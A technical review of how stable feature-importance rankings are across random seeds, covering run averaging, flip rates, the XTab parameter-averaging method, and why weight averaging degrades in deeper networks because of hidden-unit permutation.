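With data noise of 0.03 and seed noise of 0.06, the total noise is 0.067 for one run, 0.0355 for ten and 0.032 for 25, and it cannot fall below 0.03. If the gap between the two features is also 0.03, the chance of putting them in the wrong order is 33% with one run, 20% with ten and 16% with unlimited runs. At four runs, the data contributes as much variance as the seeds, so beyond that point collecting more cases may be a better use of resources than training more models.

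Drawing a new bootstrap sample for each run does not remove this limit. The spread between runs then includes an estimate of the data noise, and averaging reduces that spread. But all the bootstrap samples come from the same dataset, so the average still reflects that dataset's peculiarities. The standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ describes how much the average would change with new seeds and new bootstrap samples from the same data, so it understates how much the ranking could change in a new study.

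On the breast cancer data, the random seed and the choice of training data both affect how stable the rankings are. Caraker and colleagues counted feature pairs with flip rates above 10% in boosted-tree models. They found 162 of the 435 pairs did so when each run had its own split into training and test data, and 102 when the split was fixed and only the seed changed. In another experiment, they found 67 unstable pairs when only the seed varied and 45 when only the training rows varied. The figure of 45 probably understates the effect of new data, because each run used a random 80% of the same rows and any two runs shared about four fifths of their training rows.

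A bias common to all the runs does not shrink at all. The expected squared error of the averaged difference is

$$\text{bias}^2 + s_{\text{data}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{M} .$$

Averaging can make a biased ranking more consistently wrong. Suppose feature A is more important than feature B, but a flaw in the procedure gives B a higher expected score by 0.02, with seed noise of 0.06. A single run puts B first 63% of the time, and an average of 25 runs does so 95% of the time. The filled-in values in Golchian and Wright's wine data caused this kind of error. Uçar and Hajiramezanali suggest that averaging over trees may be one reason why random forests rank features consistently, but they point out that tree-based methods have known shortcomings in estimating importance.

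### Averages drawn from one small pool

The most direct way to check whether $M$ runs are enough is to compute several averages, each over a different set of $M$ runs, and compare them. Ten averages of 25 runs each require 250 runs. Training one pool of $N$ runs and repeatedly drawing $M$ of them at random requires fewer, but the resulting averages share runs, which makes them look more stable than they are.

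If each draw is without replacement, so that no run appears twice in the same average, two averages have $M^2/N$ runs in common on average. Their covariance is $\sigma^2/N$ and each has variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the correlation between them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/N}{\sigma^2/M} = \frac{M}{N} .$$

With a pool of 50, two averages of 5 runs have a correlation of 0.1, rising to 0.5 for averages of 25. When $M$ reaches 50, every draw contains the whole pool, so all the averages are identical and the flip rate is zero, whatever the models are like. Cumulative averages overlap too, so the same caution applies to Uçar and Hajiramezanali's ranking, which settled as they averaged more networks, up to ten.

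This problem probably explains why Caraker and colleagues found no disagreement between averages of 50 runs. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on the breast cancer data and measured how often averages of a given size disagreed about the order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area", the least stable pair. The flip rate was 45% for single models and for averages of 10, 30% for averages of 25 and 0% for averages of 50. They conclude that 50 runs settle the order, but they also estimate $\Delta/\sigma$ at about 0.15 for this pair, which means that about 120 runs are needed for a 5% misordering probability. With 50 independent runs, the formula gives a 14% chance of the wrong order, and two separate averages would disagree 25% of the time.

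Caraker and colleagues do not say whether they drew the models with or without replacement. If they drew them without replacement, every average would contain the same models, so no flips could occur. With replacement, some models would appear several times in an average and others not at all, so the averages would differ and about a quarter of comparisons should show a flip. At that rate, the chance of seeing no flips in just 20 independent comparisons is 0.3%. They therefore more likely sampled without replacement, and the result does not show what another 50 models would give.

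The average scores also leave the order uncertain. Over the 50 models, "worst perimeter" scored 0.940 and "worst area" 0.901. With $\Delta/\sigma$ at 0.15, this gap is $0.15\sqrt{50}$, or 1.06, standard errors from zero. A gap this large could easily arise by chance between two equally important features.

The researchers' main check of the formula has the same weakness. With 25 runs, they found flip rates of 3% or less for every pair with an estimated $\Delta/\sigma$ of at least 0.35. The formula gives a misordering probability of 4% and a flip rate of 8% for independent averages at a ratio of exactly 0.35. The observed rates may be lower partly because all the averages came from the same 50 models.

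Black and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing separate ensembles, but this took hundreds of networks. A researcher with only 50 runs can compare ten separate averages of 5, or two of 25. Two averages give only one comparison per pair of features, so it is better to estimate $\sigma$ from all 50 runs and use the formula to predict the flip rate.

### Adding runs in stages

Training the same large number of runs for every dataset is wasteful when many rankings are already clear after a few. Caraker and colleagues propose a rule with three stages:

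1. Train five models and use a quick screen, based on how often one model's trees split on each feature, to flag pairs that may be unstable. Stop if there are none.
2. For flagged pairs, train five more models and calculate $Z = |\bar D|/(\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M})$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated noise. Report pairs with $Z$ below 1.96 as tied.
3. If $Z$ is between 1.5 and 2.5, train 15 more models, for a total of 25, and make a final decision.

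In a survey of 37 datasets, 40% needed only the first stage, 35% stopped at the second and 25% went on to the third. This averages 11.75 runs per dataset, less than half as many as always training 25.

The second and third stages overlap, since a pair with $Z$ between 1.5 and 1.96 counts both as tied and as needing more runs. Even if such pairs go on to the third stage, the rule tends to stop too early for pairs that more runs could separate. At $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$, the expected signed value of $Z$ after ten runs is about 1.1, and $Z$ has roughly a 65% chance of falling below 1.5. The pair would then count as tied, although averaging 25 runs would order it correctly 96% of the time.

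Getting the order right also takes fewer runs than showing that a gap exists. Caraker and colleagues calculate that a test at the 5% level needs about $5.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs to detect a gap two thirds of the time. This is 47 runs when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.35 and about 250 when it is 0.15. A tie under the staged rule therefore often means there were too few runs, and it should not count as evidence that the features are equally important.

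Repeated testing creates the opposite error, which is to separate two equally important features. With a threshold of 1.96, the chance of this is 5% if the researcher tests once, after a fixed number of runs. It rises to about 9% if the researcher tests after 10 runs and again after 25, and accepts a difference in either test. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds do not allow for this and describe the rule as a practical heuristic. They mention Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which are used in clinical trials and set stricter thresholds to keep the error over all the tests at the chosen level.

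Small samples and many pairs add to the problem. With ten runs, the uncertainty in $\hat\sigma$ raises the false positive rate of a single test from 5% to about 8% unless the threshold is raised from 1.96 to 2.26. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so even a correct test at the 5% level would separate about 22 pairs by chance if all the features were equally important. A simple precaution is to use the early stages only to decide how many runs to train, then confirm the order of any close pair that matters on a new set of runs.

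## Averaging the parameters of shallow networks

In 2022, Uçar and Hajiramezanali at AstraZeneca introduced XTab, a feature-ranking method based on parameter averaging. XTab averages only the parameters of the small network that produces the mask, the list of numbers by which the model scales its input features, and not those of the whole prediction model. On synthetic data, the averaged masks ranked the important features more consistently than single masks did, but XTab's results compared with other methods were mixed.

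### How XTab works

The mask network has one hidden layer with as many units as there are features. For a case $x$, it computes

$$h=\operatorname{LeakyReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad m(x)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(Vh+c).$$

Leaky ReLU keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones, and the sigmoid turns each output into a number between 0 and 1. With ten features, this network has only 220 parameters.

Squaring the mask entries worked better in the researchers' tests than using them directly. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 but 0.1 into 0.01, so weak features almost disappear. The model then divides the masked features into overlapping subsets, two or three in most experiments, and replaces randomly chosen values in each subset with noise. A larger network, the encoder, converts each subset into a list of 1,024 numbers. The model averages these lists, and a classifier predicts from the average.

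The noise probably helps make the size of a mask entry reflect how informative the feature is. Without noise, the encoder could make up for a small mask entry with a large weight. But a large weight also amplifies any noise, so the model predicts better if an informative feature has a large mask entry.

Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the mask. With $m_{ij}$ for the mask entry of feature $j$ in case $i$, the total loss over $N$ cases and $d$ features simplifies to

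$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big[\,2m_{ij}(1-m_{ij})+m_{ij}\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is largest when an entry is 0.5, so it favours values near 0 or 1. The second term favours small entries. Their sum rises from 0 at $m=0$ to 1.125 at $m=0.75$, then falls to 1 at $m=1$. The penalty alone therefore pushes entries below 0.75 towards 0 and those above 0.75 towards 1.

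After each run, XTab keeps the mask network and discards the encoder and classifier. It repeats the training on the same data with new seeds, usually for ten runs, and averages the parameters:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ contains $W$, $b$, $V$ and $c$ from run $i$. To rank the features, XTab passes every test case through the averaged network and takes the mean mask entry of each feature.

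The averaged mask may predict poorly, so XTab trains once more to recover accuracy. It freezes the averaged mask and trains a new mask, encoder and classifier with another seed. The model adds the outputs of the two masks and divides the sum by the largest entry. The ranking comes from the averaged mask alone, but the accuracy published for XTab appears to describe the final model with both masks.

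### A dataset with a known order

The main test uses a synthetic dataset called SynRank, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and ten features, f1 to f10. All features start as independent standard normal variables. The researchers then split the cases into three groups and let a different feature determine the label in each:

| Share of cases | Change to the features | Feature that determines the label | Usual label |
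|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | f6 centred on −10 | f6 | 1 |
| 35% | f1 centred on 10 | f1 | 0 |
| 20% | None | f2 | 1 and 0 equally often |

If $z$ is the value of the determining feature, the probability of label 1 is $1/(1+e^{z})$. Uçar and Hajiramezanali expect the ranking f6, f1, f2, because f6 determines the label most often and f2 least often. The other seven features are irrelevant.

The published accuracies do not fit this description exactly. If the labels were random draws with these probabilities, the third group would be partly unpredictable, so no classifier could exceed about 93.5% accuracy. XTab reached up to 99.7% and a random forest 99.99%, so the researchers probably gave each case its more likely label.

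With labels of that kind, the expected order is reasonable but depends on how importance is measured. Refitting the best possible predictor without f6, f1 or f2 raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.20, 0.18 or 0.14 respectively, which supports the expected order. But removing any one of the three lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, because the predictor then gets half of the third group wrong. Ranking f1 above f6 is therefore a small mistake if importance is measured by loss and no mistake if it is measured by accuracy.

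Single masks occasionally ranked f1 third. The ranking settled into the expected order as the researchers averaged more masks, up to ten, and the final average gave f6 only slightly more weight than f1.

In a larger test, the researchers trained 20 masks and formed 100 averages of ten masks each. The averages varied much less than the single masks, and the important features hardly changed. However, because the pool was so small, the averages shared many of the same masks, which makes them look more stable than they are.

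The researchers also tried restraining the weights with either 20% dropout or weight clipping, which kept every weight between −0.2 and 0.2. Neither made much difference on SynRank. On three other datasets, both made the averaged rankings more stable, and clipping generally worked better than dropout. They helped single masks less, possibly because clipping stops a run with unusually large weights from dominating the average, much as normalising does in explanation averaging.

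### Ten averages against ten single runs

The better evidence of stability comes from repeating XTab in full ten times, training ten new masks each time. The researchers compared these repetitions with ten runs each of four other neural network methods. Saliency maps, the first of these, rank features by the absolute size of their gradients. The network in *TabNet* (2019) masks its inputs in several steps and adds up the masks, giving more weight to steps that contribute more to the decision. L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), selects a fixed number of features for each case, and INVASE learns a probability of selecting each feature.

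XTab put f6, f1 and f2 in the expected order every time, and no other neural method did so in more than half of its runs. But each XTab ranking combined ten runs, while each competing ranking came from one. The last column of the table shows the result of averaging each method's ten published rankings by mean rank.

| Method | Runs behind each ranking | Rankings with the expected top three, out of ten | Top three by mean rank |
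|---|---|---|---|
| XTab | 10 | 10 | f6, f1, f2 |
| Saliency maps | 1 | 5 | f6 and f1 tied, then f2 |
| TabNet | 1 | 4 | f6, f1, f2 |
| INVASE | 1 | 3 | f1, f6, f2 |
| L2X | 1 | 0 | f1, f2, f6 |

Averaging the ten TabNet rankings is enough to give the expected order. Averaging their rankings does not help INVASE or L2X, which tend to favour f1, so XTab's advantage over those two may not come only from the number of runs.

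L2X's score of zero may also be an artefact. The researchers set L2X to select as many features as were relevant, and ranked features by how often it selected them. If it picks f1, f2 and f6 in every case, they tie, and their order depends on how the software breaks ties. Eight of the ten L2X rankings list them in numerical order.

Permutation importance with a random forest and with boosted trees also gave the expected order. On this dataset, a researcher could therefore have found the right ranking with a standard method, without averaging over neural networks.

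The most important comparison missing from the paper and its appendices is with averaging the scores from the same ten masks. Without it, the experiments cannot show that averaging parameters is better than averaging scores. Uçar and Hajiramezanali do discuss ensembles, but they object that majority voting can leave features tied and that an ensemble requires storing every model. Averaging the scores instead of counting votes would avoid most ties. Storage is hardly a problem either, since ten masks for SynRank have 2,200 parameters in total, compared with about two million in a single classifier.

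The two methods would probably give similar results here. The researchers note that the averaged mask's weights reflect how often and how highly the single masks rank each feature. A simple average of the ten masks' scores would also reflect this.

### A stable ranking that may be wrong

The Switch dataset shows why repeated agreement is not enough. In this dataset f10 is centred on either 3 or −3, with equal probability. When it comes from the group centred on 3, the label depends on f1 to f4:

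$$P(Y=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(f_1^2+f_2^2+f_3^2+f_4^2-4)} .$$

Otherwise it depends on f5 to f8:

$$P(Y=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-100\sin(2f_5)+2|f_6|+f_7+e^{-f_8})} .$$

The ninth feature is irrelevant. Uçar and Hajiramezanali expect f10 to come first, f1 second and f9 last.

| Method | Most common top feature | Rankings with that feature first, out of ten | Positions of f10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTab | f10 | 10 | 1 |
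| Saliency maps | f1 | 10 | 2 |
| L2X | f1 | 10 | 2 to 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | f2 | 9 | 6 to 9 |
| INVASE | f10 | 6 | 1 to 3 |
| TabNet | f1 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

XTab and saliency maps each ranked one feature first in all ten rankings, but the feature differed between the two methods. If only one feature can be the most important, at least one method is wrong, and stability cannot show which. More runs would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from the methods rather than the seeds. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers summarised the scores. They mention taking absolute values for saliency maps but not for Integrated Gradients, so positive and negative Integrated Gradients attributions may have cancelled out.

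A good argument for putting f10 first is that it matters in every case, while each of the first eight features matters in only half of them. *Learning to Explain* also treats the switch feature as one of five relevant features in each case. But it does not rank the five, and other definitions of importance lead to a different order.

Alternatively, a feature's importance can be measured by how much accuracy the best predictor loses without it. Suppose again that each case gets its more likely label. Because of the factor of 100, f5 alone determines nearly every label in its half of the data. Without f5, the predictor must guess in that half, which lowers overall accuracy by 25 percentage points. Without f10, it cannot determine which formula applies. The two formulas disagree in half of all cases, and guessing in those cases also lowers accuracy by 25 points. By this measure f10 and f5 are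 tied, while leaving out any one of f1 to f4 lowers accuracy by only about six points. XTab ranked f5 anywhere from second to fifth, so it was less successful below first place.

The expected second place for f1 has even less support, because the first formula treats f1, f2, f3 and f4 identically.

The permutation importance results are another reason to doubt that the actual data followed the published formulas. With both tree models, permutation importance ranked f1 first and f10 second. Uçar and Hajiramezanali suggest that it failed to rank f10 first because f10 affects the label only indirectly. But shuffling f10 sends about half of the cases to the wrong formula, which should greatly reduce accuracy. Permutation importance should also reveal the importance of f5, yet it ranked f5 sixth with the boosted trees, even though their accuracy was 96.8%.

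L2X's low rankings of f10 have a known explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) calls features like f10 control flow features and shows that methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together, gain little by selecting them. If the selector picks f1 to f4 whenever f10 is positive, the predictor can use that choice to determine which formula applies, without needing f10. The predictions can be accurate even though the explanation leaves out a feature that determined them.

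### Stable orders among equal features

On two further synthetic datasets, XTab gave a stable order to features that have no true order. In the Orange dataset, the label depends on f1 to f4 through the first Switch formula, so these four features are equally important. XTab ranked them f1, f4, f2, f3 in all ten repetitions. In the XOR dataset, only f1 and f2 matter, but XTab ranked the irrelevant features f4 third and f3 fourth every time.

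Every repetition used the same training data, so chance patterns in the data could produce a fixed order, and more seeds would not remove this error. But XTab also ranked f10 last in 36 of the 40 repetitions on SynRank, Orange, XOR and a fourth dataset called Nonlinear Additive, in all of which f10 is irrelevant. A random order of the irrelevant features would put it last about six times. The datasets may share some of their random numbers, or the ranking may depend on a feature's position in the table, for example through the way XTab forms subsets. Shuffling the columns before each run would show whether position matters.

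On Nonlinear Additive, the label depends on f1 to f4 through the second Switch formula. XTab ranked f1, f4 and f3 in the top three in all ten runs, but placed at least one irrelevant feature above f2 in nine of them. The effect of f2 is small because the f1 term dominates the formula. INVASE ranked the four relevant features highest in all ten runs. The published rankings and accuracies for TabNet and L2X on this dataset are identical in every run, so the researchers probably copied one set over the other by mistake.

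### Results on real data

Uçar and Hajiramezanali also tested XTab on Adult, the income dataset. They turned each category, such as a type of job, into its own yes-or-no column, which gave 105 inputs. A mask network with one hidden layer did better in cross-validation than those with none, two or three. A shallow mask therefore suited both the prediction task and the averaging, which worked less well with five hidden layers.

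In all ten repetitions, XTab ranked age first, marital status second and weekly working hours third. Only a few neighbouring features lower in the ranking changed places. TabNet's top feature varied among marital status, education, age and capital loss.

Removing the noise from training made XTab's rankings less stable and changed which features ranked highest. Capital gain came first in five repetitions, marital status in four and age in one. Those three features took the top three places in every repetition, and working hours fell to fourth. With noise, capital gain had never ranked higher than fourth.

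The noise therefore changed the ranking itself as well as reducing random variation, and because the true order is unknown, we can't tell which version is closer to it. Integrated Gradients ranked capital gain first in all ten runs and saliency maps did so in nine, which agrees better with XTab's less stable version. Choosing the amount of noise by the stability of the ranking could therefore favour a setting that is consistently wrong.

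The second real dataset contains blog posts, and the task is to predict whether a post will receive a comment in the next 24 hours. The averaged mask gave the most weight to earlier comment counts. This is plausible, but most methods would probably find the same, so the result is weak evidence for the value of averaging.

### When the ranking improves but the loss rises

To examine how a single mask differs from the average, the researchers moved gradually from one to the other:

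$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{single}}+\alpha\,\bar\theta ,$$

with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. One single mask ranked the top SynRank features f1, f6, f2, and another ranked them f6, f2, f1. In both cases the order became f6, f1, f2 on the way to the average, while the loss increased.

This loss is the mean squared difference between the mask's feature scores and target values of 0.45 for f6, 0.35 for f1, 0.20 for f2 and zero for the rest, so it does not measure prediction error. The loss rose mainly because the irrelevant features had higher scores in the averaged mask.

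For example, suppose a single mask scores f6 at 0.40, f1 at 0.42, f2 at 0.20 and each irrelevant feature at 0.05. It wrongly ranks f1 above f6, but its loss is only 0.0025. Suppose an averaged mask scores f6 at 0.40, f1 at 0.36, f2 at 0.26 and each irrelevant feature at 0.15. It ranks the features correctly, but its loss is 0.016.

The targets are also somewhat arbitrary. They are the shares of cases in which each feature determines the label, but training does not make mask entries match those shares, and the penalty instead favours entries near zero or one. Still, the result shows that a mask can rank features correctly even when the sizes of its scores are wrong, so the scores from an averaged mask should not be used to estimate how much more important one feature is than another.

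The improvement in ranking is weaker evidence. Both single masks started with the wrong order and the averaged mask already had the right one, so the order had to improve at some point. A stronger test would use all the single masks and measure how well the averaged mask predicts without the extra training run.

### Why it fails on individual cases

Uçar and Hajiramezanali acknowledge that the averaged mask is unsuitable for explaining individual cases. In a fifth of the SynRank cases, f2 determines the label, but the averaged mask failed to rank it first. The mask also tended to favour f6 when f1 determined the label, though less strongly. A lender using an averaged credit model with the same flaw could tell an applicant that income was decisive, because it is for most people, when the real reason was something else.

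The researchers attribute this to their training objective, which rewards good predictions over the whole dataset. Averaging the weights probably adds to the problem. The mask network's sixth output corresponds to f6 in every run, so if each run raises that output's bias, the average keeps the increase. The weights that make the output vary from case to case are more likely to cancel out, because they depend on hidden units that start at random and can develop differently in each run.

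If they cancelled completely, the mask would be the same for every case:

$$\bar m_j \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} c_{ij}\right),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the output bias for feature $j$ in run $i$. Parameter averaging would then amount to averaging one score per feature, which is close to explanation averaging. This would explain why a shallow mask can survive averaging well enough to rank features, and why it loses information about individual cases. It also fits the observation that averaged weights cluster around zero. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they could do so by ranking the features by their average biases alone.

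For individual explanations on Adult, the appendix uses the final mask, which adds the newly trained mask to the averaged one. The added mask can respond to each case, but it comes from a single run, so it brings back some dependence on the seed. The only check of the final mask's stability covers one person over ten repetitions.

The researchers also note that XTab needs a search for suitable noise and subset settings, that correlated features can make its ranking hard to interpret, and that it requires many training runs. To save computation, they suggest averaging the masks from ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten models anyway. However, each model is trained on a slightly different part of the data, so the average would no longer isolate the effect of the seed.

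### Work since 2022

No independent replication of XTab seems to have appeared by late 2026, so its results come from one study of small mask networks. That study did not directly compare XTab with averaging the same masks' scores.

Later work on stable rankings has mostly averaged quantities other than weights. *Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) introduces RAMP, which fits models to many small random subsets of the cases and features, ranks the features in each subset, and averages each feature's rank over the subsets that contain it. It works with any kind of model, including tree ensembles. Paillard and colleagues compared averaging predictions with averaging explanations, a type of comparison that the XTab study lacks. A similar test of XTab would need only the ten masks from each repetition and the average of their outputs, with no new training method.

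## Why parameter averaging degrades in deeper networks

XTab's masks normally have one hidden layer. When Uçar and Hajiramezanali repeated their stability tests with five hidden layers, averaging the parameters worked less well, and on one dataset the averaged mask ranked the features differently from the masks it was made from. This is probably because the hidden units of separately trained networks are in unrelated orders, so averaging mixes weights that serve different functions, and each additional hidden layer makes the mixing worse.

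### Tests with five hidden layers

The deep mask passes its input through six weight matrices instead of two. Each hidden layer is as wide as before, so the mask for SynRank grows from 220 parameters to 660. The researchers repeated the shallow test on SynRank, Switch and Adult, with 100 averages drawn from 20 masks. They first left the weights unrestrained, then used dropout or weight clipping.

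On SynRank, the averages of clipped masks consistently ranked the three relevant features in the expected order. On Switch, both dropout and clipping made the averaged rankings more stable, and clipping helped more. But the position of f10, which the shallow version always ranked first, still varied from one average to the next.

The result was worst on Adult, where the averaged deep masks gave a ranking that did not match those of the single deep masks. If averaging had only smoothed out random differences, the rankings should have been similar, so the averaging itself must have changed the ranking.

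Clipping was enough to restore the order for SynRank, so Uçar and Hajiramezanali overstate that case when they write that their method "breaks down" for deep architectures. Their tests cover only one and five hidden layers, so they do not show where the decline begins, and the results appear as charts without numerical values. As in the shallow tests, the averages share masks from a small pool. The tests also do not compare the method with averaging the masks' scores.

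### Hidden units in a different order

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Suppose that run A learns

$$f(x)=\max(0,2x_1)+\max(0,x_2),$$

where the first hidden unit computes $\max(0,2x_1)$, the second computes $\max(0,x_2)$, and both output weights are 1. Run B learns the same function with the two units swapped. The runs agree on every prediction and every attribution. Averaging their weights position by position gives two identical units, each computing $\max(0,\,x_1+0.5x_2)$, and the averaged network computes

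$$2\max(0,\,x_1+0.5x_2)=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2).$$

The averaged network computes a different function from the two runs. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, both runs output 2 and the averaged network outputs 1. The feature ranking stays the same, however. If the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, the mean gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$ in both runs and in the averaged network.

Averaging can also destroy the ranking when the output weights have opposite signs. Suppose run A has output weights of 1 and −1, so that it computes $\max(0,2x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$. Run B again has the same units in the opposite order, so its output weights are −1 and 1. Both averaged output weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input and the two features tie.

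In general, a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units of a hidden layer. If $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases that lead into the layer and $V$ contains the weights that lead out of it, the network computes the same function after the change

$$W'=PW,\qquad b'=Pb,\qquad V'=VP^{\top}.$$

A hidden layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and five such layers in about $6\times10^{32}$. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number as $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 units. Only the inputs and outputs have fixed positions. Ordinary training doesn't favour any order of the hidden units, so two runs with different starting weights are very unlikely to end up with the same one.

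Explanation averaging and prediction averaging avoid this problem because both use each network as a whole. In the second example, the ensemble of A and B computes exactly the function that both runs learned. Black et al. and Paillard et al. found gains from these methods in networks with three or more hidden layers, so the XTab results are not a reason to avoid either method with deep networks.

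### How depth adds to the damage

A simple calculation shows how quickly the signal can shrink. Suppose that the weights in any given position are unrelated across ten runs and have a mean of zero. The standard deviation of their average is then $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times smaller than that of a single weight. Leaky ReLU does not compensate for this, because shrinking its input by some factor shrinks its output by the same factor. Leaving the biases aside, the signal shrinks by a factor of 3.2 at every weight matrix. Over the two matrices of the shallow mask and the six of the deep one, this gives

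$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\right)^{2}=\frac{1}{10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\right)^{6}=\frac{1}{1000}.$$

Shrinking every feature's signal equally would not change their order. But most of the remaining signal is also wrong. Without the activation function, the shallow mask multiplies its input by

$$\bar V\bar W=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}V_iW_k ,$$

where $V_i$ and $W_k$ are the output and hidden weights of runs $i$ and $k$. Only the ten products with $i=k$ combine weights that trained together, and they add up to a tenth of what the runs learned on average. The other 90 products connect the hidden layer of one run to the output layer of another, which gives essentially random results. With six matrices there are a million products, and still only ten of them come from a single run.

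| Hidden layers | Weight matrices | Reduction in what the runs learned | Reduction in the overall signal, which includes random products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 3 | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 | 4 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 | 6 | 100,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

If a random product is about as large as one from a single run, the two parts of the signal are about equal with one hidden layer, but the random part is about 100 times larger with five hidden layers. Real weights are not completely unrelated across runs, and products of weights that trained together are probably larger than random ones, so averaging should do less damage than the table shows.

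Qu and Horvath (2024) observed this shrinking directly in *Vanishing Feature*. They averaged the parameters of two eight-layer networks without activation functions, trained from different starting weights on images of handwritten digits. They then split the averaged network's output at each layer into a constant part, which is the output when the input is all zeros, and a part that depends on the input. The input-dependent part shrank towards zero from layer to layer, while the constant part, which comes from the biases, grew in the last layers until it dominated. Scaling the input-dependent part back up to compensate for the smaller weights reduced the problem. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on photographs, where the averaged network's output hardly depended on the image.

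Uçar and Hajiramezanali suggest that the narrow range of the averaged weights may be related to the stability of the ranking. But unrelated weights that cancel each other out would produce the same narrow range, so a narrow range does not show that the average has kept anything useful.

### What the output biases may preserve

If averaging removes so much of the signal, the shallow masks may rank features mainly through their output biases, which line up across runs. Uçar and Hajiramezanali did not test this inference.

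If averaging preserves the output biases but shrinks the hidden layer's contribution, that would explain why irrelevant features score higher in the averaged mask than in single masks. Suppose an irrelevant feature typically has a logit of −3, half from its output bias and half from the hidden layer. Its mask entry is then 0.05. If averaging shrinks the hidden layer's half tenfold, the logit becomes −1.65 and the mask entry rises to 0.16. The relevant features can still rank above it because their output biases are higher.

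This explanation is incomplete, however, because output biases also line up in deep masks and so should preserve the ranking there too. It fits the poor result on Adult only if deep masks keep less of the ranking in their output biases and more in their hidden layers. If so, clipping might help because small weights limit how much the hidden layers can contribute to a feature's score, leaving more of it to the biases.

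Researchers could test this explanation without training new masks by randomly reordering the hidden units in each of the ten masks, averaging the masks, and repeating this many times. Reordering doesn't change any individual mask's outputs or output biases, so any variation in the averaged ranking must come from the order of the hidden units. If the explanation is right, the ranking should hardly vary for shallow masks and vary much more for the deep masks trained on Adult. Ranking features by their average output biases alone should also work well for the shallow masks and poorly for the deep ones.

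### Loss between separately trained networks

Researchers knew before XTab that averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can ruin their predictions. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, which trains a model across many phones without collecting their data. The method repeatedly averages the parameters of models trained on different phones, so McMahan and colleagues tested when such averaging works. They trained two digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 200 units, on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged network had a much higher loss than either classifier when the two started from different weights, but a lower loss than both when they started from the same weights.

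Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, examined how this depends on the size of the network. They moved gradually from one network's parameters $\theta_1$ to another's, $\theta_2$, and measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss above a straight line between the two endpoints:

$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_1)-\alpha L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

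For fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer, the barrier was low with few layers and rose quickly with more. It was high for all the standard deep image classifiers the researchers tried. As networks with one hidden layer became wider, the barrier rose until they were about wide enough to fit the training data, then fell to a low value.

The effect of depth matches the difference between XTab's shallow and deep masks, although a barrier measures loss, not the order of features. The masks may be too narrow to benefit from the effect of width, because they have only 10 to 280 units per layer.

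Entezari and colleagues proposed that most of the barrier comes from the order of the hidden units. They conjectured that for wide enough networks, reordering the units of one network would remove the barrier to almost any other. They supported this with experiments on more than 3,000 networks, but proved it only for very wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

### Aligning two networks

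The conjecture suggests matching up the hidden units before averaging. Uçar and Hajiramezanali did not try this, but Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods. Activation matching runs both networks on the same cases and pairs units that give similar outputs. Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, so it needs no data. The third method searches for the order of hidden units that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but took far more computation, while weight matching usually took seconds to a few minutes.

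For a network with one hidden layer, weight matching looks for the permutation that maximises

$$\langle W_A,\,PW_B\rangle+\langle V_A,\,V_BP^{\top}\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a standard assignment problem, and a computer can solve it exactly and quickly. With two or more hidden layers, the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method improves one layer at a time and may miss the best solution. An exact match is therefore easy to find for XTab's shallow masks but not for its deep ones.

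Weight matching removed the barrier between two wide ResNets, deep networks with shortcut connections, trained on small photographs. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Narrower networks kept a barrier even after matching. Either the method failed to find the right order for their units, or the units differed in ways that reordering can't fix. Ainsworth and colleagues also tested two networks trained on different parts of a dataset, and the ensemble of the two predicted better than the network made by averaging their aligned parameters.

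In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) explained that alignment is often not enough because the outputs of matched units typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. Averaging $M$ units with a correlation of $r$ multiplies their variance by $r+(1-r)/M$, as it does for predictions. For two networks this is $0.4+0.6/2=0.7$, so the first layer loses 30% of its variance. The loss tends to build up from layer to layer. In an averaged network with 35 layers, each unit near the end gave almost the same output for every image.

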